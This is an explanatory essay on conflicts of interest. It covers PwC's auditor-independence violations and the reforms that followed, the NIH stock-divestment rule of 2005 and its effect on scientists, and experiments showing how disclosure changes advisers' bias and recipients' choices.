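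People reported 9,889 possible problems, and PwC judged 8,064 of them to be violations. Of the people whose answers the review analysed, 1,885 (about 5%) had at least one violation. Partners made up 7% of the people analysed but had 81% of the violations, and 1,301 of the 2,698 partners (48%) had at least one. Partners had more money to invest and faced a broader ban, so they were likely to have more violations than junior staff.

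The figure of 8,064 violations is higher than the number of separate mistakes. The review counted five violations if someone owned five funds from the same company, and two if a husband and wife held the same share. One audit partner had 35 violations from a single holding in a brokerage firm, because the brokerage was tied to a large financial client and he was the second partner on the audits of 35 of that client's mutual funds. The database also left out the value of the holdings. The number of people with violations is therefore a better measure than the number of violations, and 48% of partners is still very high.

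All 12 regional partners who helped run PwC's independence programme reported at least one violation; one reported 38 and another reported 34. Of the 43 partners in the firm's senior leadership, 31 reported at least one violation.

### What the brokerage statements showed

The review checked the accuracy of the March declarations using a random sample of 200 partners and 200 other professionals. They had to submit three years of tax returns, along with statements for every securities account that they, their spouses or their dependants had held since January 1997. PwC's outside lawyers removed the names, and teams of PwC auditors then compared each holding with the lists of clients and related companies. The teams also looked for gaps, such as a share sale on a tax return that did not appear in any brokerage statement.

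This meant PwC's auditors were checking their own colleagues. Fardella's team therefore repeated the work on 30 files and found four violations the auditors had missed. Such errors would make the firm look better than it was, but the team judged the results substantially accurate.

Of the 200 partners, 155 (77.5%) had at least one violation that they had not reported in March. Counting reported violations as well, 86.5% had at least one. The projection for the whole firm, with 90% confidence, was that between 1,945 and 2,220 partners had failed to report at least one violation.

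The sampled partners had reported 470 violations and left out 1,105, so their declarations captured only about 30% of the total. Partners who had reported violations were about as likely to have left out at least one (78%) as partners who had reported none (77%), so a reviewer could not have told from the forms alone which partners needed checking.

Among the sampled non-partners, 17 of the 78 managers had unreported violations, and none of the 122 more junior staff did.

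Earlier declarations had been even less reliable. In August 1998 PwC asked all its partners whether they had sold the investments that the merger had made off-limits, and 281 reported a violation. In March 1999, 842 partners reported violations that PwC attributed to the merger. The warning about criminal charges and the publicity around Tampa probably encouraged people to check their holdings more carefully. The fiscal 1997 forms at both predecessor firms were even worse tests of compliance, because staff could read them as asking only whether they complied on the day they signed, so someone who had owned a client's shares all year could sell them the day before and truthfully sign.

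### How innocent were the violations?

PwC had a reasonable defence. Most violations seemed inadvertent, nearly half came from the merger, and many would have been lawful under the narrower rules then under discussion.

The report partly supports the claim that the violations were inadvertent. Fardella and colleagues concluded that most came from excusable mistakes, laxity and insensitivity to the rules, and only one person admitted deliberately failing to report a violation. The firm's electronic client list was also easy to misuse, because a search for "Acme Stores Inc." would find nothing if the company was listed as "Acme Stores Corporation". The pattern of omissions also looks more like ignorance than concealment, since audit partners, who presumably knew the rules best, had left out an average of 2.8 violations each, compared with 10.3 for management consulting partners.

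But the most common reason people gave, for 3,545 violations (44%), was that they hadn't checked the list. Some partners had relied on a broker or a secretary to check for them, and some had never read the firm's policy. Calling these violations "inadvertent" is generous, especially when the people involved check other people's records for a living. The violators also supplied these reasons themselves. Reviewers interviewed 46 people from the sample, most of them with lawyers, and the report did not assess whether individual explanations were credible.

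The merger explains fewer of the violations than it first appears to. PwC attributed 46% of the reported violations to it, but when Fardella's team checked 363 of PwC's classifications, about a quarter were wrong, though some of those errors understated the merger's role. Among the violations that sampled partners had failed to report, only about a third came from the merger.

The argument about the narrower rules is the strongest of the three. Only 385 of the 8,064 reported violations (about 5%) involved a client that the person was working for, and 138 people committed them. Many of the others would probably have been lawful under the rule adopted in November 2000. The exact share is unknown because that rule still covered partners in the lead audit partner's office, and the report gives no figure for their violations.

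Even fewer cases involved partners' own audit work. Two of the 200 sampled partners had not fully declared an interest related to a client group for which they did audit work. One had reported a large joint account at a client bank, but not that he had done audit work for a subsidiary of the bank and its affiliated mutual funds. The other had about $20,000 in a mutual fund while leading the audit of a company in the same corporate family. The report projected that between about 5 and 84 partners in the whole firm had a violation connected with audit work, whether declared or not.

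The review found little evidence that financial interests had distorted PwC's audits, though it did not examine that question. The SEC looked at the 52 client groups involved in violations reported by people serving a client, and it continued to process those clients' filings normally. Shares that a partner had forgotten she owned also could not have influenced her audits.

PwC's credibility was damaged because it had told the public that it was independent of its clients, based on declarations that turned out to be wrong for most of its partners. Those declarations were inaccurate even if a later rule change could make the holdings lawful. In 1998, neither investors nor PwC could tell a harmless, forgotten mutual fund from a large stake that an audit partner was hiding.

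### Tracking every holding

PwC had previously asked partners to work out which of their own investments were forbidden and report those. The SEC's order required the firm to have partners disclose every security they held, and then every purchase or sale within five business days. The firm had to compare these holdings with its list of restricted companies. If it found a match, it had five business days to tell the partner, who had another five to sell.

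PwC's new system, KnowledgeCurve, also covered managers' investments. It matched securities by their standard identification numbers, which avoided the trouble with matching company names. When the firm took on a new client, the system was supposed to notify anyone whose holding had just become forbidden.

Because a partner could still leave out an account, the order also required annual audits of randomly chosen people's portfolios. PwC planned to start with its senior management. These audits were probably the most important part of the reform, since automatic matching can find only the holdings that someone has entered.

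The firm also made its professionals take a test on the rules, and about 38,700 of roughly 39,000 had passed by January 2000. Several people in the sample said they first understood how broad the rules were while studying for the test. PwC was still deciding on punishments at that point, which could range from a letter of admonishment to dismissal. Before the random check began, the firm had discovered six people who had failed to report violations in March, and five of them had resigned or lost their jobs.

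PwC was unlikely to be the only firm with this problem. In June 2000 the SEC's staff announced a voluntary look-back programme for other large accounting firms. The firms agreed to review their recent compliance and improve their controls. In return they received a safe harbour, under which the SEC's staff would not pursue many of the past violations that came to light, though it did not cover the most serious kinds. Giving up some punishment in exchange for information seems sensible when most violations are minor and nobody knows where the serious ones are.

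The SEC's rule of November 2000 included a similar bargain. It relaxed the restrictions for thousands of accountants but demanded better evidence that firms were following them. A firm does not lose its independence because of one person's violation if that person did not know about it, the firm corrects it promptly and the firm has adequate controls. For the largest firms, those controls must include an automated system for tracking the investments of partners and managers.

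### An outside overseer

Until 2002 the American accounting profession largely supervised itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can discipline them. The SEC oversees the board. Each year inspectors visit every firm with more than 100 public-company clients, and they visit smaller firms at least once every three years.

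The Act also addressed conflicts other than personal shareholdings, though it still allowed companies to pay their own auditors. It barred auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping to their audit clients, required the lead audit partner to rotate off after five years, and made some members of an audit team wait a year before taking senior financial jobs at the client.

Evidence on whether all this improved audits is mixed, and little of it concerns shareholdings. Researchers often test auditors' independence by studying going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the next year and which clients would rather not receive. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the fees auditors earned from other services and their willingness to issue these warnings. That counts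 against the idea that such fees compromised auditors, at least in this decision. Auditors may have been protecting their reputations or worrying about lawsuits.

The case for outside inspection is stronger. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether their countries let the PCAOB inspect them. Those the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways from those that refuse, and the additional warnings were not necessarily accurate. Still, the result is consistent with what happened at PwC, where people gave fuller answers once they thought someone might check.

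### The rules in 2026

When the PCAOB began, it adopted the independence standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) as a temporary measure. More than twenty years later, those standards are still in place, and some conflict with newer versions of the requirements. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the board could revise or rescind them. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The SEC has its own legal authority to set auditor independence standards, as his office noted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025).

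Removing the board's duplicate rules would not end its inspections, and a single set of rules might be easier to follow. PwC's staff attributed almost a fifth of the violations they reported in 1999 to misunderstanding the rules.

Hohl also promised to update the SEC staff's published answers to common questions about independence. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that in June he denied that the SEC was trying to weaken the standards. He gave two reasons for a review. Private equity firms are buying into accounting firms, which creates new potential conflicts, and some large multinationals say that independence restrictions leave them with no choice of auditor because only a few firms are big enough to serve them. The FDA has a similar difficulty finding specialists without industry ties.

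In July Hohl set out three steps for the review: update the staff answers, work with the PCAOB to align its rules with the SEC's, and possibly revise the SEC's own rules. He said a proposal to revise the SEC's rules would come in 2027 at the earliest (Center for Audit Quality, *Conversation with SEC Leaders*, 2026). Cohn reported in August that the AICPA has also been considering how private equity and technology affect its independence rules (*AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, 2026).

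On 5 August 2026 the SEC announced a unit to investigate misconduct by accountants and auditors. In *The SEC’s Mixed Message* (2026), the law firm Bracewell expects the unit to concentrate on repeated and egregious violations rather than sweep for technical ones. That would leave most checks on personal shareholdings to audit firms and PCAOB inspectors.

The PCAOB voted in September to relax QC 1000, its new standard on how firms monitor the quality of their own work (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The board's proposal included dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). PwC's experience is a reason to want such an evaluation, since the firm's leaders had called the Tampa violations aberrant before an outsider supervised a proper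 check. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

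## The 2005 divestment rule at the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds research at universities and employs thousands of scientists. Some of them run clinical trials that can determine whether a company's product succeeds. Before 2005, NIH scientists could consult for drug companies and own shares in them, under restrictions that officials applied case by case. In February 2005, NIH banned the consulting and told a large part of its staff to sell the shares.

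Opponents of rules like this often say the rules drive experts away. Peña, Mineiro and Whelan reviewed the evidence in *Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts on Recruiting and Retaining* (2014), written for the White House science office, and found it mostly anecdotal. They found only two surveys of scientists on the subject, both about the NIH rule.

### From company payments to a ban

The rule followed press reports and congressional hearings about NIH scientists who had taken fees and shares from drug and biotechnology companies. A review found that dozens of them had broken existing restrictions on consulting, according to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*. California Healthline's *NIH Improperly Implicated Many Scientists for Alleged Conflicts of Interests* reported that the investigation also wrongly implicated many others.

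On 1 February 2005 NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, announced "drastic" reforms (Science News, *NIH tightens its ethics rules*), which took effect two days later. Staff could no longer work, even unpaid, for drug, biotechnology or medical device companies, for health care providers and insurers, or for institutions with NIH grants. Exceptions included treating patients and teaching university courses. Anyone doing banned work had 30 days to stop, or up to 90 with an extension.

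Employees whose jobs required them to file a financial disclosure report could own no shares in these companies, nor could their spouses or minor children. Other employees could keep up to $15,000 of shares in each company, counting the whole household's holdings. According to NIH's *Questions and Answers for Employees*, staff had 150 days to sell, until early July, though they could ask for longer.

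The NIH Catalyst (2005), the agency's newsletter, reported that the mood was mostly sombre at a staff meeting the day before the rule took effect, though scientists laughed when they heard they could probably still accept a Nobel Prize.

Many employees asked why they couldn't keep their shares and recuse themselves. NIH replied that it would not let employees' investments determine which work they could do. The law also required employees to stay out of matters affecting the competitors of companies they owned shares in, so a few holdings could rule out a lot of work. And because biomedical companies often merge, license each other's products and change their names, employees might break the law without realising it.

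The government received more than 1,400 comments on the rule, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, answered the main objections in the final version, *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements for Employees* (2005). Some employees argued that NIH was not a regulator and so did not need a regulator's rules. HHS replied that NIH's findings and priorities affect companies every day, and that FDA employees had been subject to similar limits since 1972. Others asked why the rule covered spouses and children who had no influence over NIH's work. HHS pointed out that the criminal conflict-of-interest statute already treated their holdings as the employee's own.

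A more practical objection was that the rule covered too many people. The Assembly of Scientists, a group of NIH researchers, proposed sorting employees into several categories and writing rules for the risks in each. HHS accepted part of the argument but did not adopt the full scheme.

### The narrower rule of August 2005

The final rule, published on 31 August, kept the ban on consulting for companies but reduced the number of people who had to sell shares. The requirement to sell applied to "senior employees", such as NIH's director, the heads of its institutes, and their scientific and clinical directors. California Healthline put their number at about 200.

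| | February 2005 | August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to sell | Staff who filed financial disclosure reports, and other staff above the limit | Senior employees above the limit |
| Limit per company | Zero for those who filed reports, $15,000 for others | $15,000 |
| Funds specialising in health care | Forbidden for those who filed reports | Up to $50,000 in total |
| Time to sell | 150 days from 3 February | Normally 90 days from the due date of the holdings report |
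| Consulting for drug companies | Banned | Banned |

Senior employees already at NIH had to file the report by 31 October 2005, so they normally had until late January 2006 to sell. Both limits matched the general exemptions for US officials and, like them, applied to the current value of a household's combined holdings.

The new limit still allowed a large total stake in the industry. A senior employee could own $15,000 in each of several companies, as long as these shares and any health care funds made up less than half of the household's investments. With a $400,000 portfolio, she could hold $15,000 in each of 13 companies, or $195,000 in total. A 5% fall across the industry would then cost her $9,750. The divestment rule would not require her to sell, though the criminal statute might still bar her from decisions that affect the whole industry.

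Most other employees went back to case-by-case review, which HHS had called unworkable six months earlier. HHS planned to make it work by adding ethics staff and training, and by holding employees responsible for knowing what they owned. Relying on employees in this way is risky, since the sampled partners at PwC had declared only about 30% of their violations.

HHS kept a wider disclosure requirement. Between a third and a half of NIH's employees, including the staff who ran clinical trials, had to report what they held in affected companies and its value. NIH could order any of them to sell those holdings if a conflict would interfere with their work.

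### How a forced sale works

NIH's rule covers shares in any company significantly involved in researching, developing or making drugs, medical devices or similar products. HHS cited two other agencies that ban investments in whole industries. Federal Aviation Administration staff cannot own shares in airlines or aircraft manufacturers, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency bans investments in banking.

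An employee who learns that a holding is forbidden must report it and sell it within a fixed time. Government-wide ethics rules normally allow no more than 90 days, but an agency can grant longer in cases of unusual hardship. NIH's rule exempts diversified funds and pensions from a previous employer, and lets the director make exceptions in special circumstances. HHS gave the example of a senior employee who inherits forbidden shares a few months before retiring.

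Selling can also trigger a large tax bill, because the US taxes investors' profits when they sell shares. A certificate of divestiture lets federal employees put off this tax. The employee asks her agency's ethics official for one, describing the shares and agreeing to sell them. The official explains to the Office of Government Ethics why the sale is reasonably necessary, and that office decides whether to issue the certificate. The employee must have the certificate before she sells, and after selling she has 60 days to put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds.

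Suppose an institute director bought drug company shares for $80,000 and sells them all for $200,000. She puts what is left after tax into an index fund, which rises by 30% before she sells that too. Assume a tax rate of 20% on both sales.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on selling the shares | $24,000 | $0 |
| Amount invested in the fund | $176,000 | $200,000 |
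| Value of the fund after a 30% rise | $228,800 | $260,000 |
| Taxable profit on the fund | $52,800 | $180,000 |
| Tax on selling the fund | $10,560 | $36,000 |
| Money left | $218,240 | $224,000 |

The certificate leaves her $5,760 better off, much less than the $24,000 in tax she avoided at first, because the Internal Revenue Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* (26 U.S.C. 1043) carries her untaxed profit over to the new investment. For tax purposes, she is treated as having paid $80,000 for the fund, not $200,000. If she had put only $150,000 into the fund and kept $50,000 in cash, she would have owed tax on $50,000 of her profit straight away.

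The certificate covers only capital gains, so it doesn't help with profits from employee share options that the law taxes as ordinary income. Special government employees, the category that includes most outside members of federal advisory committees, can't get a certificate. An expert who sells shares to join an FDA committee therefore pays the tax immediately.

### Nuclear regulators and central bankers

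The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, bars many of its employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning securities issued by any company on a list (5 CFR 5801.102). The list includes companies that hold or are seeking licences for nuclear power plants. A list is easier to follow than NIH's description because an employee can look a company up. It suits an industry with a limited number of large companies, but in biotechnology it would quickly go out of date because new companies appear all the time.

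The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tightened its rules after a trading scandal. In September 2021 the presidents of its regional banks in Dallas and Boston, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, announced their resignations after criticism of trades they had made in 2020, though Rosengren cited his health. Rules adopted in February 2022 bar senior officials from buying individual shares. Officials must generally give 45 days' notice of other trades and keep investments for at least a year. The notice period makes it harder to profit from inside information, which a limit on holdings does not address. But even an official who owns only index funds has a stake in interest rate decisions, because they affect the whole market.

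### Did the scientists leave?

In 2006 NIH surveyed its staff, and about 8,000 people, roughly half the workforce, responded. NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results* reports that 73% expected the rules to improve the agency's credibility with the public, but 56% expected them to hurt recruitment and 55% retention. The shares expecting harm were higher among scientists, at about three-quarters and 72% respectively, according to Peña and colleagues.

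Almost 40% of tenured and tenure-track scientists said they had started looking for another job, or considered it, because of the rules. Ezekiel Emanuel, NIH's head of clinical bioethics, called the results a "wake-up call" in The Scientist's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*. But personnel records for 2005 showed no change in the rate at which NIH scientists resigned or retired.

Those records are reassuring but limited, because the rule was less than a year old and most employees no longer faced forced sales by August. The resignation rate could also have stayed steady even if NIH had lost a few outstanding scientists, and it excludes people who turned down jobs there.

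The second survey, *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies* (Zinner, DesRoches and colleagues, 2010), took place after the rules had had more time to work. The researchers mailed a questionnaire to 900 NIH scientists and administrators between October 2008 and January 2009, and reported a response rate of 70.1%. According to Peña and colleagues, 564 people responded, which is 63% of 900, so the published rate presumably leaves out people who turned out to be ineligible.

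| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any relationship with industry | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| Consulting | 33.1% | 7.8% |
| Seat on a scientific advisory board | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Articles per researcher per year | 5.29 | 5.26 |

The rules seem to have reduced scientists' ties with industry, as intended. Some ties remained because the rules allowed certain activities with closer oversight. These figures are self-reported, and some scientists may have been reluctant to admit to banned work. Even so, the fall in consulting is too large to dismiss easily.

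The number of articles hardly changed, which is evidence against the claim that the rules badly damaged research. But scientists may have published as many papers while doing less useful work, or may have lost contacts that would have helped turn discoveries into treatments.

The scientists were unhappy with the rules. In the survey, 80% called them too restrictive and 77% said they hindered NIH's mission. Among administrators, 78% said the rules had hurt recruitment. Many administrators help to hire people, so their views on recruitment are useful, but they made up only 11.5% of respondents, or about 65 people.

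A survey of current staff can't show how many people left NIH or chose not to join because of the rules, so it could miss the most serious harm. But respondents may also have exaggerated the harm, since some had lost consulting income and would gain if NIH relaxed the rules.

The evidence on public trust is even weaker. In the later survey, 45% of respondents thought the rules had improved public trust, but they were scientists guessing what the public thought. Neither survey included members of the public or measured whether scientists' judgments became less biased after they gave up their financial interests.

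To learn more about recruitment, NIH proposed to interview 400 people from a pool of more than 24,000 grant applicants, reviewers and other scientists who might want to work there, and to survey former employees. That would have been a much better test, but no such survey appears in the 2014 review.

The case against divestment is weaker than the complaints suggest, because much of the anger was about the limits on outside work. In NIH's own survey, those limits did the most to shape opinions of the rules. A consulting ban takes away income and professional contacts, whereas someone who sells shares can invest the money elsewhere. Peña and colleagues interviewed 28 officials, scientists and others, who generally said that most people with a financial conflict were willing to sell their holdings or recuse themselves.

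Some people have good reason to refuse to divest. Peña and colleagues' interviewees mentioned recruits with stock options controlled by a start-up, who may be unable to sell, and scientists on loan to the government for about two years, who may not want to give up long-term investments for a short job. The government could well lose these people's expertise under a strict divestment rule. But the NIH data give little reason to think that most scientists would leave rather than sell shares they can easily replace.

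## The coin-jar experiment and what disclosure does to advisers

NIH made its senior scientists sell shares, but institutions more often require only disclosure. Disclosure can do harm even though readers are free to ignore the warning, because it can change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about it.

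### Guessing the value of a jar

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University anonymously played either advisers or estimators for six rounds. In each round, the estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator.

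Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for one more than $5 off. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. A guess $3 too high would earn the estimator $2.50 and the adviser $4. In one of these two groups, the conflict was disclosed in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion, while in the other it was kept hidden.

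Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could tell exaggeration from honest error. Everyone received $7.50 plus their earnings from one round picked at random.

Cain, in his dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported the averages in full. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
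|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, their suggestions were $7.10 above those estimates. Estimators became more sceptical and discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses still went up.

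The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but the estimators still earned less because they were paid for each jar separately and their guesses were more scattered. Large errors in both directions cancelled out in the average.

The hidden conflict cost the estimators only 5 cents a jar compared with honest advice, while disclosing it cost them another 34 cents. The difference arose partly because people tended to undervalue the jars, so moderately inflated advice moved their estimates closer to the truth. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar were worth what the advisers in the accuracy group privately thought. Estimators then earned $2.42 with honest advice, $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, so the conflict and its disclosure did about equal harm.

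The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and the estimators' errors were statistically significant. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and the rises in their guesses (p = 0.19) and in their discounting (p = 0.11) could easily be due to chance. Only 43 advisers had a conflict, and the analysis left out two extreme suggestions, of one cent and $4,000, from the same person.

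### Why advisers exaggerated and estimators believed them

Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. One is strategic. An adviser who wants a guess of $22, and expects a wary estimator to subtract $3, will suggest $25. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The coin-jar experiment could not separate the two, because both push the advice upwards.

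A later experiment with lotteries found tentative evidence of moral licensing. Advisers who had steered a partner to the worse of two lotteries could then privately choose either one for themselves. Only 33% took the better lottery when their conflict was hidden, as if they wanted to believe their own advice, compared with 62% when they had disclosed it. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with bigger prizes.

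Estimators who take the warning seriously still have a hard job, because they can't learn from a disclosure how much to subtract. Suppose an estimator knew that advisers with hidden conflicts inflate their suggestions by $3.32. Subtracting that amount from the suggestion of an adviser whose conflict was disclosed would still leave it $3.78 too high.

People also find it difficult to ignore a number they have heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain described an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. The figure pulled the students' answers towards it. Telling some of them that it came from someone trying to raise or lower their answers made no significant difference.

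Cain suggested that many people also think of conflicts of interest as a problem of deliberate corruption. If so, they will allow too little for bias in an adviser who seems honest. Patients who accept that doctors in general can be biased rarely suspect their own doctor.

### House prices and a replication

People tended to undervalue the coins, which was a weakness of the first experiment, so the team ran a second one with 261 people, using houses near the campus that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses, and both learned the real sale prices of the second and third houses before moving on to the next. This gave estimators a chance to catch an adviser who exaggerated.

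Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000 on average, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested about $255,000. Privately, both groups thought the houses were worth about $203,000 to $204,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Estimators earned 87 cents a house with disclosure, compared with $1.37 without it and $1.86 when the adviser had no conflict. Their guesses were about $8,000 higher with disclosure, though that difference was not significant.

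In 2019, Sunita Sah, a management researcher now at Cornell University, published a direct replication of the main house-price study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Her advisers also gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Like Cain and colleagues, she found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' guesses higher or less accurate. When she combined the data from both studies, however, recipients earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers therefore looks fairly solid, at least for people playing this kind of game, but the harm to recipients is less certain.

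### Distrusting the advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can also put social pressure on the recipient. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers in Pittsburgh and asked one person in each pair to choose between two lotteries, A and B, while the other gave advice and watched. Both could see the prizes, and in a pre-test 98% of people preferred A. Advisers with a conflict won something only if their partner chose B.

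When the conflict was hidden, 42% of the choosers took B, compared with 76% when advisers disclosed it. Disclosure made the choosers trust the advice less, but it also worked as a request for a favour: they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. With more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30% to 75%.

Sah and colleagues then tested ways to relieve the pressure. When the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 77% of choosers took B. That fell to 60% when the disclosure came from the instructions instead, and to 43% when choosers also knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure. Privacy also helped. Of the choosers who heard a disclosure and decided in front of the adviser, 71% took B at first, but only 41% kept that choice once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. But even among people who made their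 only choice in private, 42% took B after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one.

In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) identified a related worry among people receiving advice, that turning it down after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of bias.

All this matters most when evaluators deliver their findings face to face, as on a committee, because someone reading a published report has little reason to do its author a favour. In meetings, the results support having staff announce the conflict, as the FDA does with its waivers.

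In the lottery experiments, however, disclosure did not significantly change how many advisers recommended B. The share rose from 77% to 88% in the first experiment and from 83% to 88% in the second, but fell from 76% to 64% in the one on private choices. This may be because an adviser choosing between A and B can't exaggerate by degrees, as an adviser naming a price can.

### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

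In the experiments described so far, the researchers imposed the conflict. Real evaluators can often avoid one by refusing a fee or selling shares. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether the prospect of disclosure would lead advisers to avoid conflicts.

The advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. Recipients earned $5 if they guessed within 10 dots of the right number. In the first experiment, advisers had no choice about their conflict of interest. They earned $5 for any overestimate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. In the second, they could choose to be paid either $10 for an overestimate of at least 100 dots or $5 for an accurate guess.

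| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict imposed** | | |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Recipient's earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| **Conflict optional** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Recipient's earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure more than doubled what recipients earned. Most of the advisers who refused gave ethical reasons, and those who refused earned less on average than those who accepted ($1.79 against $3.33). Among those who accepted, advice was no more biased with disclosure than without it, though only 17 advisers accepted a conflict they had to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein suggested that people find it harder to feel that disclosure entitles them to give biased advice when they have chosen the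 conflict themselves.

A third experiment, with 248 pairs, gave a similar result. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 24% when it was optional. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so. Optional disclosure may have worked this well because the researchers told recipients when an adviser had declined to disclose. Readers of an ordinary report may never notice that a declaration is missing.

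These results suggest that disclosure works best for interests that are easy to give up. A PwC partner who had to publish her shareholdings would probably buy shares in companies the firm didn't audit. A cancer specialist at this month's FDA meeting can't undo the consulting fees she took last year, so at that meeting she is more like the advisers who had no choice. Knowing she will have to disclose may still put her off taking fees next year.

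### Can paid judges be unbiased in private?

An evaluator may sincerely believe a biased finding, whereas moral licensing and strategic exaggeration both assume that advisers know their advice is biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people who work for one side can still form an impartial view when they have a financial incentive to do so.

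In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged five difficult, hypothetical accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Making their own valuation before judging the company's made no significant difference.

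The gap is modest, but the auditors were only imagining the client. They also had reasons to guard against bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

In the second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Afterwards each agent gave the researchers a valuation that the agent's client would never see. Agents earned a $3 bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

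The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same information. When the researchers asked how much their role had affected their valuation, the agents' answers added up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The agents knew they were biased but greatly underestimated the size of the bias, so they couldn't correct for it.

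Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, the experiment can't rule out an effect. The more useful finding is that the bias appeared even among agents on a flat fee.

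A third experiment, in which every agent received a flat fee, produced a smaller gap of $5.2 million. Over half the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. If this is right, threats of punishment will do little to prevent it. PwC's warning about criminal charges could persuade a partner to declare forgotten shares, but it couldn't make her notice that she had become too generous to a client. Selling the shares might not be enough either if she still worked for that client.

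### Experts with reputations

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public who played for a few dollars and had no professional reputation to lose. But a testing company that exaggerates may lose clients, and a scientist who does so may lose her colleagues' respect.

Concern for reputation might reduce the need for disclosure. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, and that it can make the problem worse.

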